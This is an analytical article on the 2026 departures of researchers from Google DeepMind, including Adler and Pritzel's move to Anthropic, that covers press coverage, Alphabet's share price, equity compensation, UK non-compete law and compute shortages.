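It is also not public whether Adler belonged to the strike team. McNamee, The Decoder and heise name only Borgeaud, Brin and Kavukcuoglu. Adler probably did belong, since Bloomberg described him as having a key role in AI coding and the team was Google's main effort in that field, but a company of Google's size has other coding projects. Even less is known about Pritzel's job. "Pretraining" could mean that he chose data, designed the network, forecast results from small runs, kept the big run stable or did several of these. The consequences of losing him would be quite different depending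 on which he did.

In August, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Brin had been urging key AI staff for months to commit fully to Gemini. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), a Chinese account that seems to draw on the same reporting, cites insiders who explained Google's lag by saying that coding lacked resources because computing power was limited and Gemini's leaders disagreed with each other. They also complained that Google's procedures made it slower than its rivals.

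If they were right, Google lacked more than talent. Even an excellent coding researcher can't do much with too few chips and several leaders who want different things. Google might have had trouble in coding even if Adler had stayed, which makes his departure harder to interpret.

### How much do two people matter?

People who think individual researchers matter greatly usually cite their judgement. Axios wrote that the most sought-after researchers know which ideas to pursue and how to run enormous experiments, and that they attract other good scientists. The code that such a researcher leaves behind doesn't show colleagues why the researcher abandoned other ideas.

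Borgeaud gave an example of this judgement in his podcast interview, where he said that his team has "a certain budget of complexity", according to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*. The team will often accept a simpler version of an idea that performs slightly worse if it leaves room for later improvements. Researchers can't learn from a benchmark when to do that. A newcomer would probably choose the version with the best score, and the problem would appear months later, when the next idea didn't fit.

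A deal Google was discussing in August suggests that it puts a high value on small groups. It was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for a deal with Mechanize, a startup of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software, according to a Business Insider report relayed in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). That is more than $40 million per employee. The sum is a poor measure of what one researcher contributes, because part of it would presumably be for the company's technology and Google was in a hurry. But the talks do show that Google was not relying only on its existing staff.

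On the other hand, the size of the team suggests that Google depended less on any one researcher. Borgeaud said that 150 to 200 people worked on Gemini's pretraining every day, across data, model design, infrastructure and testing. By that count, Pritzel was less than 1% of the team. Borgeaud described much of the daily work as running experiments, monitoring them and collecting results. Many people can do this work, and he expected AI agents to take it over. When an engineer leaves, Google also keeps the software that lets a training run continue through hardware failures.

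Much of the knowledge is public. Amirkhanyan and colleagues, at Google, rebuilt the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, using different software and chips. Their version matched the original on tests that used data the model had not seen. But the institute had published everything, including data, code, settings and logs, and the model has only 7 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that a team can repeat a large piece of work when it is fully documented, but it shows little about who could have made the original choices, or made them for a model many times the size.

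Chinchilla is a better test, and it partly supports both views. Four people shared the main credit for a result that changed how the whole industry divided its computing budgets, which is as clear a case as any of a few researchers mattering. But 22 people wrote the paper, and the work took more than 400 training runs on DeepMind's machines. Once it was published, any competent laboratory could follow its advice, though the ability to make the next such discovery remained scarce.

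This suggests that Google's greater loss was what Adler and Pritzel might have worked out next, since their colleagues had years to absorb their methods and Google kept the code and the records. The Next Web was right that "two departures do not unmake" Gemini, but there was a risk to models that Google had not yet designed. Google would probably feel Adler's absence sooner but also recover from it sooner, because coding researchers can run many short experiments and correct a mistake within weeks. A bad decision in pretraining may stay hidden until a run is over. If Pritzel helped make those decisions, his absence would matter most on the next big run, but it might hardly matter if he was one of many people who carried them out.

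## Who else left Google that summer, and when did people begin to speak of an exodus?

Adler and Pritzel were two of at least ten prominent researchers and engineers whose departures from Google became public between the start of 2026 and early August. Four of the ten left for rival laboratories, five left to start companies, and one resigned over a military contract. A small technology site was already writing about a "talent exodus" by 20 June, when only Noam Shazeer and John Jumper had announced they were leaving. Better-known outlets began using the word "exodus" after Bloomberg's report of 24 June, and it was in headlines by mid-August.

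The dates in this table are the days when the news came out, which may be some way from anyone's last day at work.

| Date in 2026 | Person | Role at Google | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | David Silver | Reinforcement-learning researcher behind AlphaGo | Ineffable Intelligence, his own startup |
| 17 June | Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering, co-lead of Gemini | OpenAI |
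| 19 June | John Jumper | Vice president and engineering fellow, co-creator of AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| 24 June | Jonas Adler | Researcher on AI coding for Gemini | Anthropic |
| 24 June | Alexander Pritzel | Researcher on pretraining for Gemini | Anthropic |
| June | Alex Turner | AI safety researcher | Resigned over Google's Pentagon deal |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop, a new company |
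| 5 August | Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow, builder of Google's core infrastructure | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August | Oriol Vinyals | DeepMind vice president, co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August | Quoc Le | Researcher, co-founder of Google Brain | Discovery Loop |

### The other departures up to June

For some time, researchers had been leaving DeepMind to found companies or join rivals. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to start Reflection AI, as Nolan recounts. Silver left after nearly 13 years, and investors put $1.1 billion into his startup at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited more than a dozen top researchers from DeepMind and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, according to Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026).

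Shazeer's departure was bigger news. In 2017 he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model. He had left Google once before, frustrated that it was slow to turn a chatbot he had helped build into a product. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from his startup, Character.AI, and bring him back.

Shazeer most likely announced his move on Wednesday 17 June, Californian time, though press accounts give three different days. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), dated 17 June, and Business Insider both give Wednesday. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, gives Thursday, and the copy of Shazeer's post in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) is dated 18 June. These accounts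 are consistent if he posted late on Wednesday in the United States, when it was already Thursday in Europe. Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* gives 16 June, which fits none of the others. Reuters reported that it was unclear when he would leave.

Jumper posted on X on Friday 19 June that he was leaving, and Singh reported it the same day in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

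Unlike the others, Turner was not lured away by a rival. In April, Google had agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Turner had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team and lobbied inside the company against the deal. In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, also resigned over the company's military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. He is not in the table because he didn't work on Google's AI models. Both resignations are evidence of discontent, but neither can be used to judge whether Google could match a rival's offer.

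### What the report of 24 June added

Before 24 June, a defender of Google could dismiss both famous departures as exceptions. Shazeer had left before, and he was unusual enough that Google had paid billions to have him. Jumper had made his name in biology, so his exit did not obviously weaken Gemini. Business Insider wrote that the contest for researchers had entered its "celebrity era", a phrase that also suggested these were not typical employees.

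Albergotti made this case most fully in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* (2026), an article for the news site Semafor that he last updated early on 24 June. He argued that the departures of top researchers are "often bigger PR headaches than operational ones". He thought the next breakthroughs were more likely to come from ten brilliant recent graduates than from one executive who had made big discoveries years earlier.

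Adler and Pritzel fit this argument badly. Few people outside the field had heard of them, so their leaving was not much of a public-relations problem in itself. They were working contributors to Gemini, neither executives nor recent graduates, and they were going to the same competitor at the same time. If the danger to a laboratory lies below the top ranks, as Albergotti argued, the news about them was more worrying than the news about Jumper.

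Julia Love said in her interview with Bloomberg that the moves, following those of the previous week, had "sparked concerns about who else may be on the way out". There had been little reason to ask that about Gemini's ordinary researchers when the only people named as leaving were a Nobel laureate and an inventor of the transformer.

Still, the two additional departures were weaker evidence of a general exodus than they seemed. Adler, Pritzel and Jumper had worked together on AlphaFold for years, and all three chose Anthropic within a week. Each may have concluded independently that Google had become a worse place to work, or one may have decided to leave and the other two decided to go with him. The four founders of Discovery Loop clearly made a joint decision. If the three AlphaFold colleagues did too, the ten people in the table may have made as few as five separate decisions.

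Because researchers left in groups, a count of names exaggerates how many people had separately lost faith in Google. The losses are just as large, though, and the group departures may even be bad news for the company. Axios pointed out that one major departure can set off others, and a laboratory can lose a working team very quickly when its researchers leave together.

### The changes of 5 August

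Six weeks after Bloomberg's report, four of Google's best-known engineers and researchers left together. Dean had spent 27 years at the company and co-founded Google Brain in 2011. He and Ghemawat had built much of the infrastructure Google still runs on. Vinyals and Le had co-written an influential 2014 paper on training AI systems with large amounts of data. Their new company, Discovery Loop, will do research in machine learning, science and engineering.

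Cai writes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had until recently led the development of Gemini together. All three had now left Google, exactly seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement.

Google parted with the four on good terms, at least in public. In a message published in Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told staff that Google would be a founding investor in Discovery Loop, supply its cloud computing and work with it on research into machine-learning systems. These arrangements make the loss less severe than four defections to OpenAI would have been, but they don't make it harmless. Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic, and that didn't reassure anyone about losing Jumper. Pichai wrote that he was "excited to support" Dean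 in trying something new, though Turner, in a note he added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* that day, said that Pichai had tried to keep him.

On the same afternoon, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continued to run Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company. Many people counted his change of role among the departures, though he did not leave. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini's development and the rest of the laboratory's daily work. His title was senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reported to Pichai.

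The change was smaller than it looked, because Hassabis had already handed over much of the job. Two people familiar with his thinking said the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had forced him out (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Friends of an executive have a motive to describe his exit as voluntary, but several other accounts agree on the handover. The Information wrote that Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis told staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Some support also comes from an engineer who complained to Nolan of never having seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini.

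The evidence that Dean had also stepped back is weaker. Albergotti wrote that Dean had few direct reports and did not run a major division. The Information reported internal "chatter" that he had become less central to Gemini. Cai's description of him as a co-lead until recently could still be consistent with this, since a senior scientist can keep a title while others take over the decisions. But office gossip is poor evidence that Google hardly needed him, and it wouldn't apply to Vinyals in any case.

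A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected, although the company announced them on the same day. Alphabet gave Cai no explanation for the timing. The moves may well have been separate decisions that Google announced together to get them over with. If so, it was a damaging choice, because outsiders naturally saw them as one event. In a post he later deleted, former Google researcher Peter J. Liu wrote, "The Gemini leadership left", and predicted that more people would follow. The reaction inside the company was more mixed. Cai's source said senior leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini towards products.

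### How "exodus" became the usual word

By 20 June, the small technology site Nokiapoweruser had an article about Shazeer and Jumper with "talent exodus" in its web address. This may be the earliest use of "exodus" for these departures, though two people are too few for an exodus in the ordinary sense.

Larger outlets varied in tone before Bloomberg's report. On 23 June Axios wrote of "a flurry of departures across major AI labs", with Google hit hardest. It listed Shazeer's and Jumper's exits from Google alongside Barret Zoph's second departure from OpenAI and Nvidia's hiring of the team at a startup called Essential AI, among others. But it distinguished Shazeer and Jumper, who had truly defected from one lab to another, from Nvidia's deal, which it saw as the kind of consolidation expected among startups. Kahn was far less restrained in his *Fortune* newsletter the same day, which opened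 with a "giant sucking sound" that he identified as talent leaving DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic.

After the report, The Decoder wrote that Google "appears to be hemorrhaging key AI researchers" and called the departures an exodus. TechCrunch, in the version Ammon News reposted, called them "a concerning trend" and said it could continue as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. The Next Web suggested that Google's departure rate had begun to look "more like a verdict" than a series of individual choices.

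The exodus story began before the report of 24 June. Kahn's opening, written the day before, is as dramatic as anything that came after it. But before the report, most writers were asking whether the loss of two stars meant that Google had a problem. Afterwards they were more willing to treat the departures as a trend and predict that it would continue. Two more names were enough to cause this shift, partly because they came so soon after the first two.

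The August departures then seemed to confirm the prediction. Reuters used the subheading "Brain drain" in its 5 August story. The same day, *Fortune* described "a string of exits" in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Five days later, Nolan used the word "exodus" and called the period one of the most damaging stretches of departures in DeepMind's history. On 18 August, The Week used the word in the headline of *Google* (2026), which continued "An exodus of AI talent".

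By then, "exodus" was being used for several kinds of moves. Adler and Pritzel had gone to a competitor, Dean had founded a company with Google's money, Turner had resigned on principle, and Hassabis had changed jobs without leaving. Only four of the well-known people who left that summer went to rivals, though a reader who saw the word "exodus" would probably have imagined many more. Staff records would be needed to tell whether many less famous employees were also leaving for rivals, and the June coverage made little use of them.

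### What the share price shows

Investors seemed to take the first departures very seriously. On Monday 22 June, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% during trading and closed down 5.08%, a loss of about $225 billion in market value, according to Kim's *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers* (2026). Thairath's *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year* (2026) reported that it was the steepest one-day fall since May 2025. US stock exchanges had been closed on Friday for Juneteenth, so Monday was the first chance to trade on news of Jumper's departure, though traders had already had Thursday to react to Shazeer's.

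Other outlets published different numbers. A simple check is to divide the value lost by the percentage fall, which gives the company's value before the fall:

| Source | Reported fall | Reported loss | Implied value before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 5.08% | $225 billion | $4.4 trillion |
| The Next Web | roughly 6% | over $245 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| Outlook Business | nearly 5% | about $270 billion | $5.4 trillion |

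Alphabet had only one value at the previous close, so some of these figures must be wrong or come from different times of day. Kim's are the most credible because they are precise and refer to the close. Outlook Business dates the fall to 19 June, when the exchanges were shut. The Next Web misstated Alphabet's total value and attributed the whole fall to Jumper's exit.

That attribution is the more serious mistake, because much else was happening. A *Fortune* headline beside Kahn's newsletter reported that markets had tumbled worldwide as the US Federal Reserve reset expectations, and that SpaceX had lost $400 billion in value. Quartz (2026) mentioned two other sources of pressure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the Wall Street Journal that AI was becoming a commodity and that reliance on the dominant providers should shrink. Alphabet had also raised $141 billion in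 debt and equity since October to pay for AI infrastructure, which may have made its shareholders more nervous about any bad news.

SpaceX matters because Alphabet owns nearly 5% of it, according to *Alphabet plunges 6.8% after two top AI researchers depart and SpaceX slumps*, on the investing site Rallies. But the direct effect was small. Even if SpaceX lost the entire $400 billion that day, Alphabet's share would have been about $20 billion, less than a tenth of the fall in Alphabet's own value.

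Thairath reported that Alphabet did worse than both the Nasdaq index and other large technology companies, so the general fall in the market doesn't fully explain the drop in its shares. The departures are the most obvious candidate for the rest. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told reporters that the departures raised the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI". A fair estimate of their effect would subtract the fall in comparable companies from Alphabet's 5%, and would certainly be less than the $225 billion in the headlines.

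Even a fraction of the loss on 22 June would far exceed the value of two employees. The full loss was more than 80 times the $2.7 billion that Google had reportedly paid for the deal that brought back Shazeer and a group of his colleagues. Investors presumably took the two departures as a clue and were reconsidering Google's whole position in AI.

The shares fell only slightly after the report of 24 June. Traders trying to measure the damage to Gemini should have cared more about losing two people who worked on its coding and pretraining than about losing Jumper, who is best known for his work on proteins. Perhaps they had already priced in further departures. More likely they recognised Jumper's name but not Adler's or Pritzel's, in which case the small fall is no evidence that Google could easily do without them.

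On 5 August the shares fell again, by 4% according to Cai, Albergotti and The Information. Nolan reported around 5%, but *Fortune* published her story before trading ended, so the lower figure is probably the closing one. The reports don't compare the fall with the rest of the market. Investors learned of Hassabis's change of job and the loss of Dean and his co-founders at almost the same time, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the fall.

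### Google's reply

Google's first responses were courteous and brief. The company said it was grateful for Shazeer's "meaningful contributions", RTTNews' *Gemini AI project co-lead Noam Shazeer leaves Google to join OpenAI* reported. It thanked Jumper in similar terms, and Hassabis replied to Jumper's post by praising what they had achieved together with AlphaFold.

After the shares fell, Google began to defend itself. At an advertising festival in Cannes that week, Hassabis told Albergotti on stage that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench of any of the labs". He called the job market "ferociously competitive", said there was a lot of movement between all the leading laboratories, and added, "We win our fair share of the top talent." A spokesperson said that the small number of departures would not affect Google's overall trajectory. The company also told Business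 Insider that it was confident of attracting people from rival laboratories, though it did not name any.

The claim that Google has a deep bench is believable, and outsiders accepted it. But it doesn't answer the worry very well, because a deep bench is less help in replacing the few people who decide what a team should try. Samira Khan, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote in a post defending the company that its density of talent made it resilient, but conceded that "there is just one Noam Shazeer". Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management similarly told Cai in August that Google had a deep bench but that losing Dean and his three co-founders would "leave a mark for some time".

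Hiring figures could test Hassabis's other claim, about a fair share of the top talent, but he gave none in Cannes. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai pushed back against the doubts in July, after record results in the cloud business. Cloud revenue had risen by 82%, but customers in that quarter were paying for chips, software and models that already existed, so the figure had little bearing on whether Google could keep the people who would build the next ones.

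In August Google still said that people moved regularly between technology companies, and it pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work. Later that month *Fortune* asked Google about new figures on how many researchers DeepMind was hiring and losing, but the company's representatives did not respond.

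## What could Anthropic offer, and how soon could they start there?

Anthropic could offer Adler and Pritzel shares in a company that was preparing to go public, which it did on 19 November 2026. But anyone who joined in June 2026 had missed the large gains that Anthropic's early staff made. They may have had to wait months to start, because British employers can keep departing researchers from joining a rival in ways that California law doesn't allow. Neither their pay at either company nor the terms on which they left Google are public.

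### How a share award turns into money

Senior AI researchers usually receive a large part of their pay in shares. The most common form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to hand over a share later if the employee is still at the company. The company offers an award worth $V$ dollars and divides it by the share price at the time, called the grant price, to get the number of shares:

$$n = \frac{V}{P_{\text{grant}}}, \qquad \text{later value} = n\,P_{\text{later}} = V \times \frac{P_{\text{later}}}{P_{\text{grant}}}$$

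The number of shares stays the same afterwards, so the employee gains or loses from the day of the grant.

The employee earns the shares gradually, which is called vesting. On a typical four-year schedule, a quarter of the award vests each year. Someone who resigns after two years loses the unvested half, and a rival that wants to hire them usually has to make up for the loss.

Young companies often grant stock options instead, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price. If that price is $5 and a share is later worth $50, the holder gains $45 per share. While the share is worth less than $5, the option is worth nothing.

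Employees of a listed company such as Alphabet can sell vested shares almost immediately, except during restricted periods around financial results, but employees of a private company have to find a buyer the company will accept. Some Anthropic employees had sold shares this way before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Anthropic's terms limit how soon shareholders can sell after a listing. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's results for 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*). The restrictions on other holders also end in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that these releases could depress the share price, because they would more than double the number of shares available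 for trading within 76 days. This matters little to someone hired in the summer of 2026, who would have had few vested shares to sell.

### Ten million dollars at each company

Suppose a researcher in June 2026 could choose between $10 million in Alphabet shares and $10 million in Anthropic shares. Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion, and Anthropic's last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion. If the share price rises by 50%, either award is worth $15 million. But Alphabet has to add about $2 trillion in value to get there, and Anthropic only about $480 billion.

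The arithmetic alone doesn't show that Anthropic's shares were the better bet. Investors who bought at a $965 billion valuation were already counting on very fast growth. If they judged that growth correctly, Anthropic's shares were riskier than Alphabet's and no more of a bargain. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, said after the listing that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

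Unlike an investor, a researcher whose shares collapse loses time but no savings, and can resign and negotiate a new award elsewhere. If the shares soar, the researcher can stay and keep an award priced at the old level. A volatile share price is therefore worth more to a researcher whom several laboratories want to hire than to someone who has to buy the shares.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. That is 55% more than in May, but some of the increase was new money from investors. Without the $81.3 billion raised in the offering, the valuation rose about 47% in six months, close to the 50% in the example.

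Whether a new recruit received that gain depends on when Anthropic fixed the number of shares. The table shows what $10 million would have bought at three prices. The May price is an estimate that assumes a 47% rise per share.

| Price used to fix the number of shares | Shares for $10 million | Value on 20 November, at $88.30 a share |
|---|---|---|
| About $56.50, estimated for May 2026 | 177,000 | $15.6 million |
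| $83, the offer price | 120,000 | $10.6 million |
| $97.17, the close on the first day | 103,000 | $9.1 million |

Employers often set the grant price when a recruit starts work or shortly afterwards, though they can agree to set it earlier. If Anthropic waited to set the price until Adler and Pritzel arrived, and they arrived after 19 November, they never had pre-IPO equity, contrary to the usual explanation for their move.

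### What Anthropic's earlier staff received

Anyone negotiating with Anthropic in late June knew that a listing was likely. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It said only that this gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It left the price blank but set out the kinds of shares, including a special class that lets employees vote on a few matters. That class has no economic rights, so it isn't part of their pay.

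EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports figures from the final prospectus, which listed about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units outstanding. At $83 each, the underlying shares were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees.

Fore described this sum as wealth that employees "now hold", which overstates what they had. The restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not yet vested. Employees would also have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, and then pay tax.

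The average is also a poor guide to what any one person received. Fore cites a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites another estimate of 600, with up to 2,800 employees above $10 million. Both estimates must come from models, because the prospectus gives only totals.

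The early hires did so well because their options had an average exercise price of $2.91, and the shares were worth more than 28 times that. For an award priced at the May valuation to grow that much, Anthropic would have to be worth about $27 trillion, more than six times as much as Alphabet in June. A researcher who joined in 2026 could still become very rich, but mainly by negotiating a large award. To have $100 million after a 50% rise, the recruit would need an initial award of $67 million.

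### What Google could offer them to stay

Kahn wrote that Google had already given some people at DeepMind a special class of stock options that vested on an accelerated schedule, because companies such as Meta were offering them gigantic pay packages. He thought Shazeer and Jumper were probably among those who had the options, but he did not confirm it, and he did not discuss Adler or Pritzel.

Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also makes leaving cheaper. If $10 million vests evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after 18 months gives up $6.25 million. If it vests over two years, they give up $2.5 million. Google would have to keep making new awards to give researchers the same financial reason to stay. A cash retention bonus can avoid this problem if employees who leave early have to repay it, but it isn't publicly known whether Google offered one to either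 man.

Google had far more money than Anthropic, so it could also have matched the size of any award, but not the type of share. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), but Alphabet's other businesses were so large that its shares gave staff only a small part of any rise in Anthropic's value.

### Did they go for the money?

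Kahn thought money was unlikely to explain why Shazeer and Jumper left, though he considered it the simplest explanation. Both were already very well paid, and Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal that brought him back to Google. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times over four years and did not think money was his main motive. He believed Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity.

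This judgement deserves some weight because the reporter knows the man. But people rarely show a journalist how much they care about money, and Kahn himself pointed out that being rich is different from having wealth that lasts for generations. A scientist who would never move for pay alone may also find it easier to leave when the new employer is about to go public.

Kahn's argument is also hard to extend to Adler and Pritzel. He published it the day before Bloomberg reported on them, and it relies on Shazeer's fortune and Kahn's own acquaintance with Jumper. Neither Adler nor Pritzel is known to have had a payout like Shazeer's. They were surely well paid, but a large award might have changed their lives more than Shazeer's.

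Fore reported that Anthropic had increasingly tried to hire people who cared more about the work than the money. This is weak evidence about the motives of those who accepted, because candidates who knew of this preference had a good reason to sound idealistic, and in 2026 even idealists would have been offered valuable shares. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei raised a broader concern about money, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes.

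Money explains why people left Google better than it explains why they chose Anthropic. In June, observers expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public within months, although OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Someone interested only in a stock market listing could have chosen either company, but all three AlphaFold colleagues chose Anthropic. Pay probably made the move easier for Adler and Pritzel, but it is unlikely to be their only reason.

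### Why researchers in London may have to wait

Nolan described Adler, Pritzel and Jumper as London-based, so English law probably governed their contracts with Google. English law gives employers two main ways to delay an employee's move to a competitor.

An employee on garden leave must serve out a notice period at home. They are still paid and still owe loyalty to the company, so working for a rival would breach their contract. They also lose access to colleagues and internal systems, and their knowledge of the company's plans gradually goes out of date. Depending on the terms of the award, shares may continue to vest during the leave, which would make the wait less costly.

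A non-compete clause applies after the job ends, and the employer doesn't have to pay the person for that time. English courts treat such a clause as void for restraining trade unless the employer has a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets, and the clause goes no further than is reasonably necessary. A year might be reasonable for someone who knows the design of an unreleased model, but not for someone who knows little that a rival could use. Employers often subtract any garden leave from the non-compete period because a court is more likely to accept a shorter total.

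It is therefore hard to predict whether a court would enforce a particular clause. Few researchers want to test one against a much richer opponent while their new employer waits, so even a doubtful clause can keep a researcher from starting a new job.

California, by contrast, makes nearly all non-competes void under Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, with exceptions for cases such as the sale of a business. Most employees there can also resign without notice, so a company can't impose a long garden leave on someone who wants to go. A Gemini researcher at Google's headquarters in Mountain View can therefore resign and start at Anthropic in San Francisco within days.

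Since 2024, California has also treated void non-competes as unenforceable regardless of where the employee signed them. But an English court doesn't have to follow California's statute when it interprets an English contract, so a Londoner who moved to San Francisco to avoid a non-compete would be taking a risk, especially if they meant to come back.

### Jumper's year of leave

Business Insider reported on 23 June that Jumper had one year of garden leave, citing one source familiar with the matter. That is plausible, because former DeepMind employees told reporters in April 2025 that the lab was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, and Jumper was senior enough to be an obvious candidate for the maximum.

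If the leave began when Jumper announced his departure, he could not start at Anthropic until about June 2027 unless Google released him early. He would still have been on Google's payroll in August, when Nolan counted him as already gone, but journalists often treat an announced departure as a completed one. A year of garden leave could also include a handover, with Google keeping Jumper at work for a few weeks and then sending him home for the rest of his notice.

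A year is a long time in this field. Kahn noted that in the roughly four months between two major Gemini releases, Anthropic updated its Claude Opus model twice and introduced a new class of models, Mythos. By June 2027, much of what Jumper knew about Google's plans would be of little use to a rival, though his scientific judgement would keep more of its value.

Adler and Pritzel may not have had the same terms as Jumper. They were less senior, which suggests a shorter leave, but they worked directly on Gemini, where Google had more to lose from a quick move to a rival. If their leave began around 24 June, anything shorter than about five months would have let them start before Anthropic listed, while six months would have delayed their start until late December. Their start date could also have affected the value of their shares, if Anthropic set the grant price that day.

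### What the law forbids them to take along

Trade secret law still applies after the leave ends, in both California and Britain. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't have it. British rules adopted in 2018 use a similar definition. At an AI laboratory, these laws could cover a model's parameters, unpublished training code, the exact data mixture and the results of failed experiments.

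A researcher must not take these things, whether on a memory stick or in their head, but the rule is easier to enforce against copied files because copying leaves evidence. Google's self-driving car business, Waymo, alleged in 2017 that Anthony Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber later bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Nothing public suggests that Google has accused Adler or Pritzel of taking anything.

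The law does not stop people from using their skill. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a poultry company and set up a competing business, using what he knew about the company's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal in England ruled that this information was not secret enough to protect after he left. In the United States, under the 2016 Act, a court can't restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. It needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse it.

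In pretraining, it can be hard to separate what a researcher may share from what he must keep confidential. Pritzel can tell Anthropic how to forecast a large training run from small ones, because the Chinchilla paper made the method public, but he can't lawfully share Google's unpublished measurements. Suppose Google spent two months testing a mixture of data that failed. If a colleague at Anthropic proposed the same mixture, Pritzel couldn't lawfully reveal the result, but he would probably remember it and might argue for a different experiment. Google would find that almost impossible to detect, which is a good reason for it to prefer a long garden leave to a lawsuit.

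## Was a shortage of computing power driving researchers out of Google?

Google designs its own AI chips, yet in 2026 its researchers complained that they couldn't get enough of them. At least two former researchers who have since started companies, Andrew Dai and Ioannis Antonoglou, have said they left because Google wouldn't put enough computing power into the work they believed in. Meanwhile, Google was renting and selling large numbers of chips to Anthropic, which was hiring Google's staff. No source links Jonas Adler's or Alexander Pritzel's move to the shortage, and the explanation fits Adler better than Pritzel.

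### How a chip designer can run short

Google's TPUs are used mainly by researchers training and testing models, by Google's own products, and by paying cloud customers. Julia Love told Bloomberg's viewers in June that Google had "a lot of mouths to feed". Some customers rent TPUs in Google's data centres. Ojha explains in *Beat, Build, Bleed* that Google has also begun to sell whole systems for installation elsewhere.

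Google designs the chips but depends on other companies for parts. Demis Hassabis blamed part of the shortage on "a few suppliers of a few key components", according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. The usual example is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and comes from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix. Tunguz (2026) wrote after Alphabet's April earnings call that Google also couldn't build data centres fast enough. Sundar Pichai said on that call that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. By then, customers had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work, over twice what the cloud business had earned in the previous year.

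In July, The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that the shortage had caused tension inside Google and forced Google Cloud to turn down outside deals. Google's engineers were working on a chip with Gemini's design built into it, which they projected would produce 6 to 10 times as much text for the same electricity. Because the chip would be for running finished models, it would help researchers with new ideas only indirectly, by freeing ordinary TPUs.

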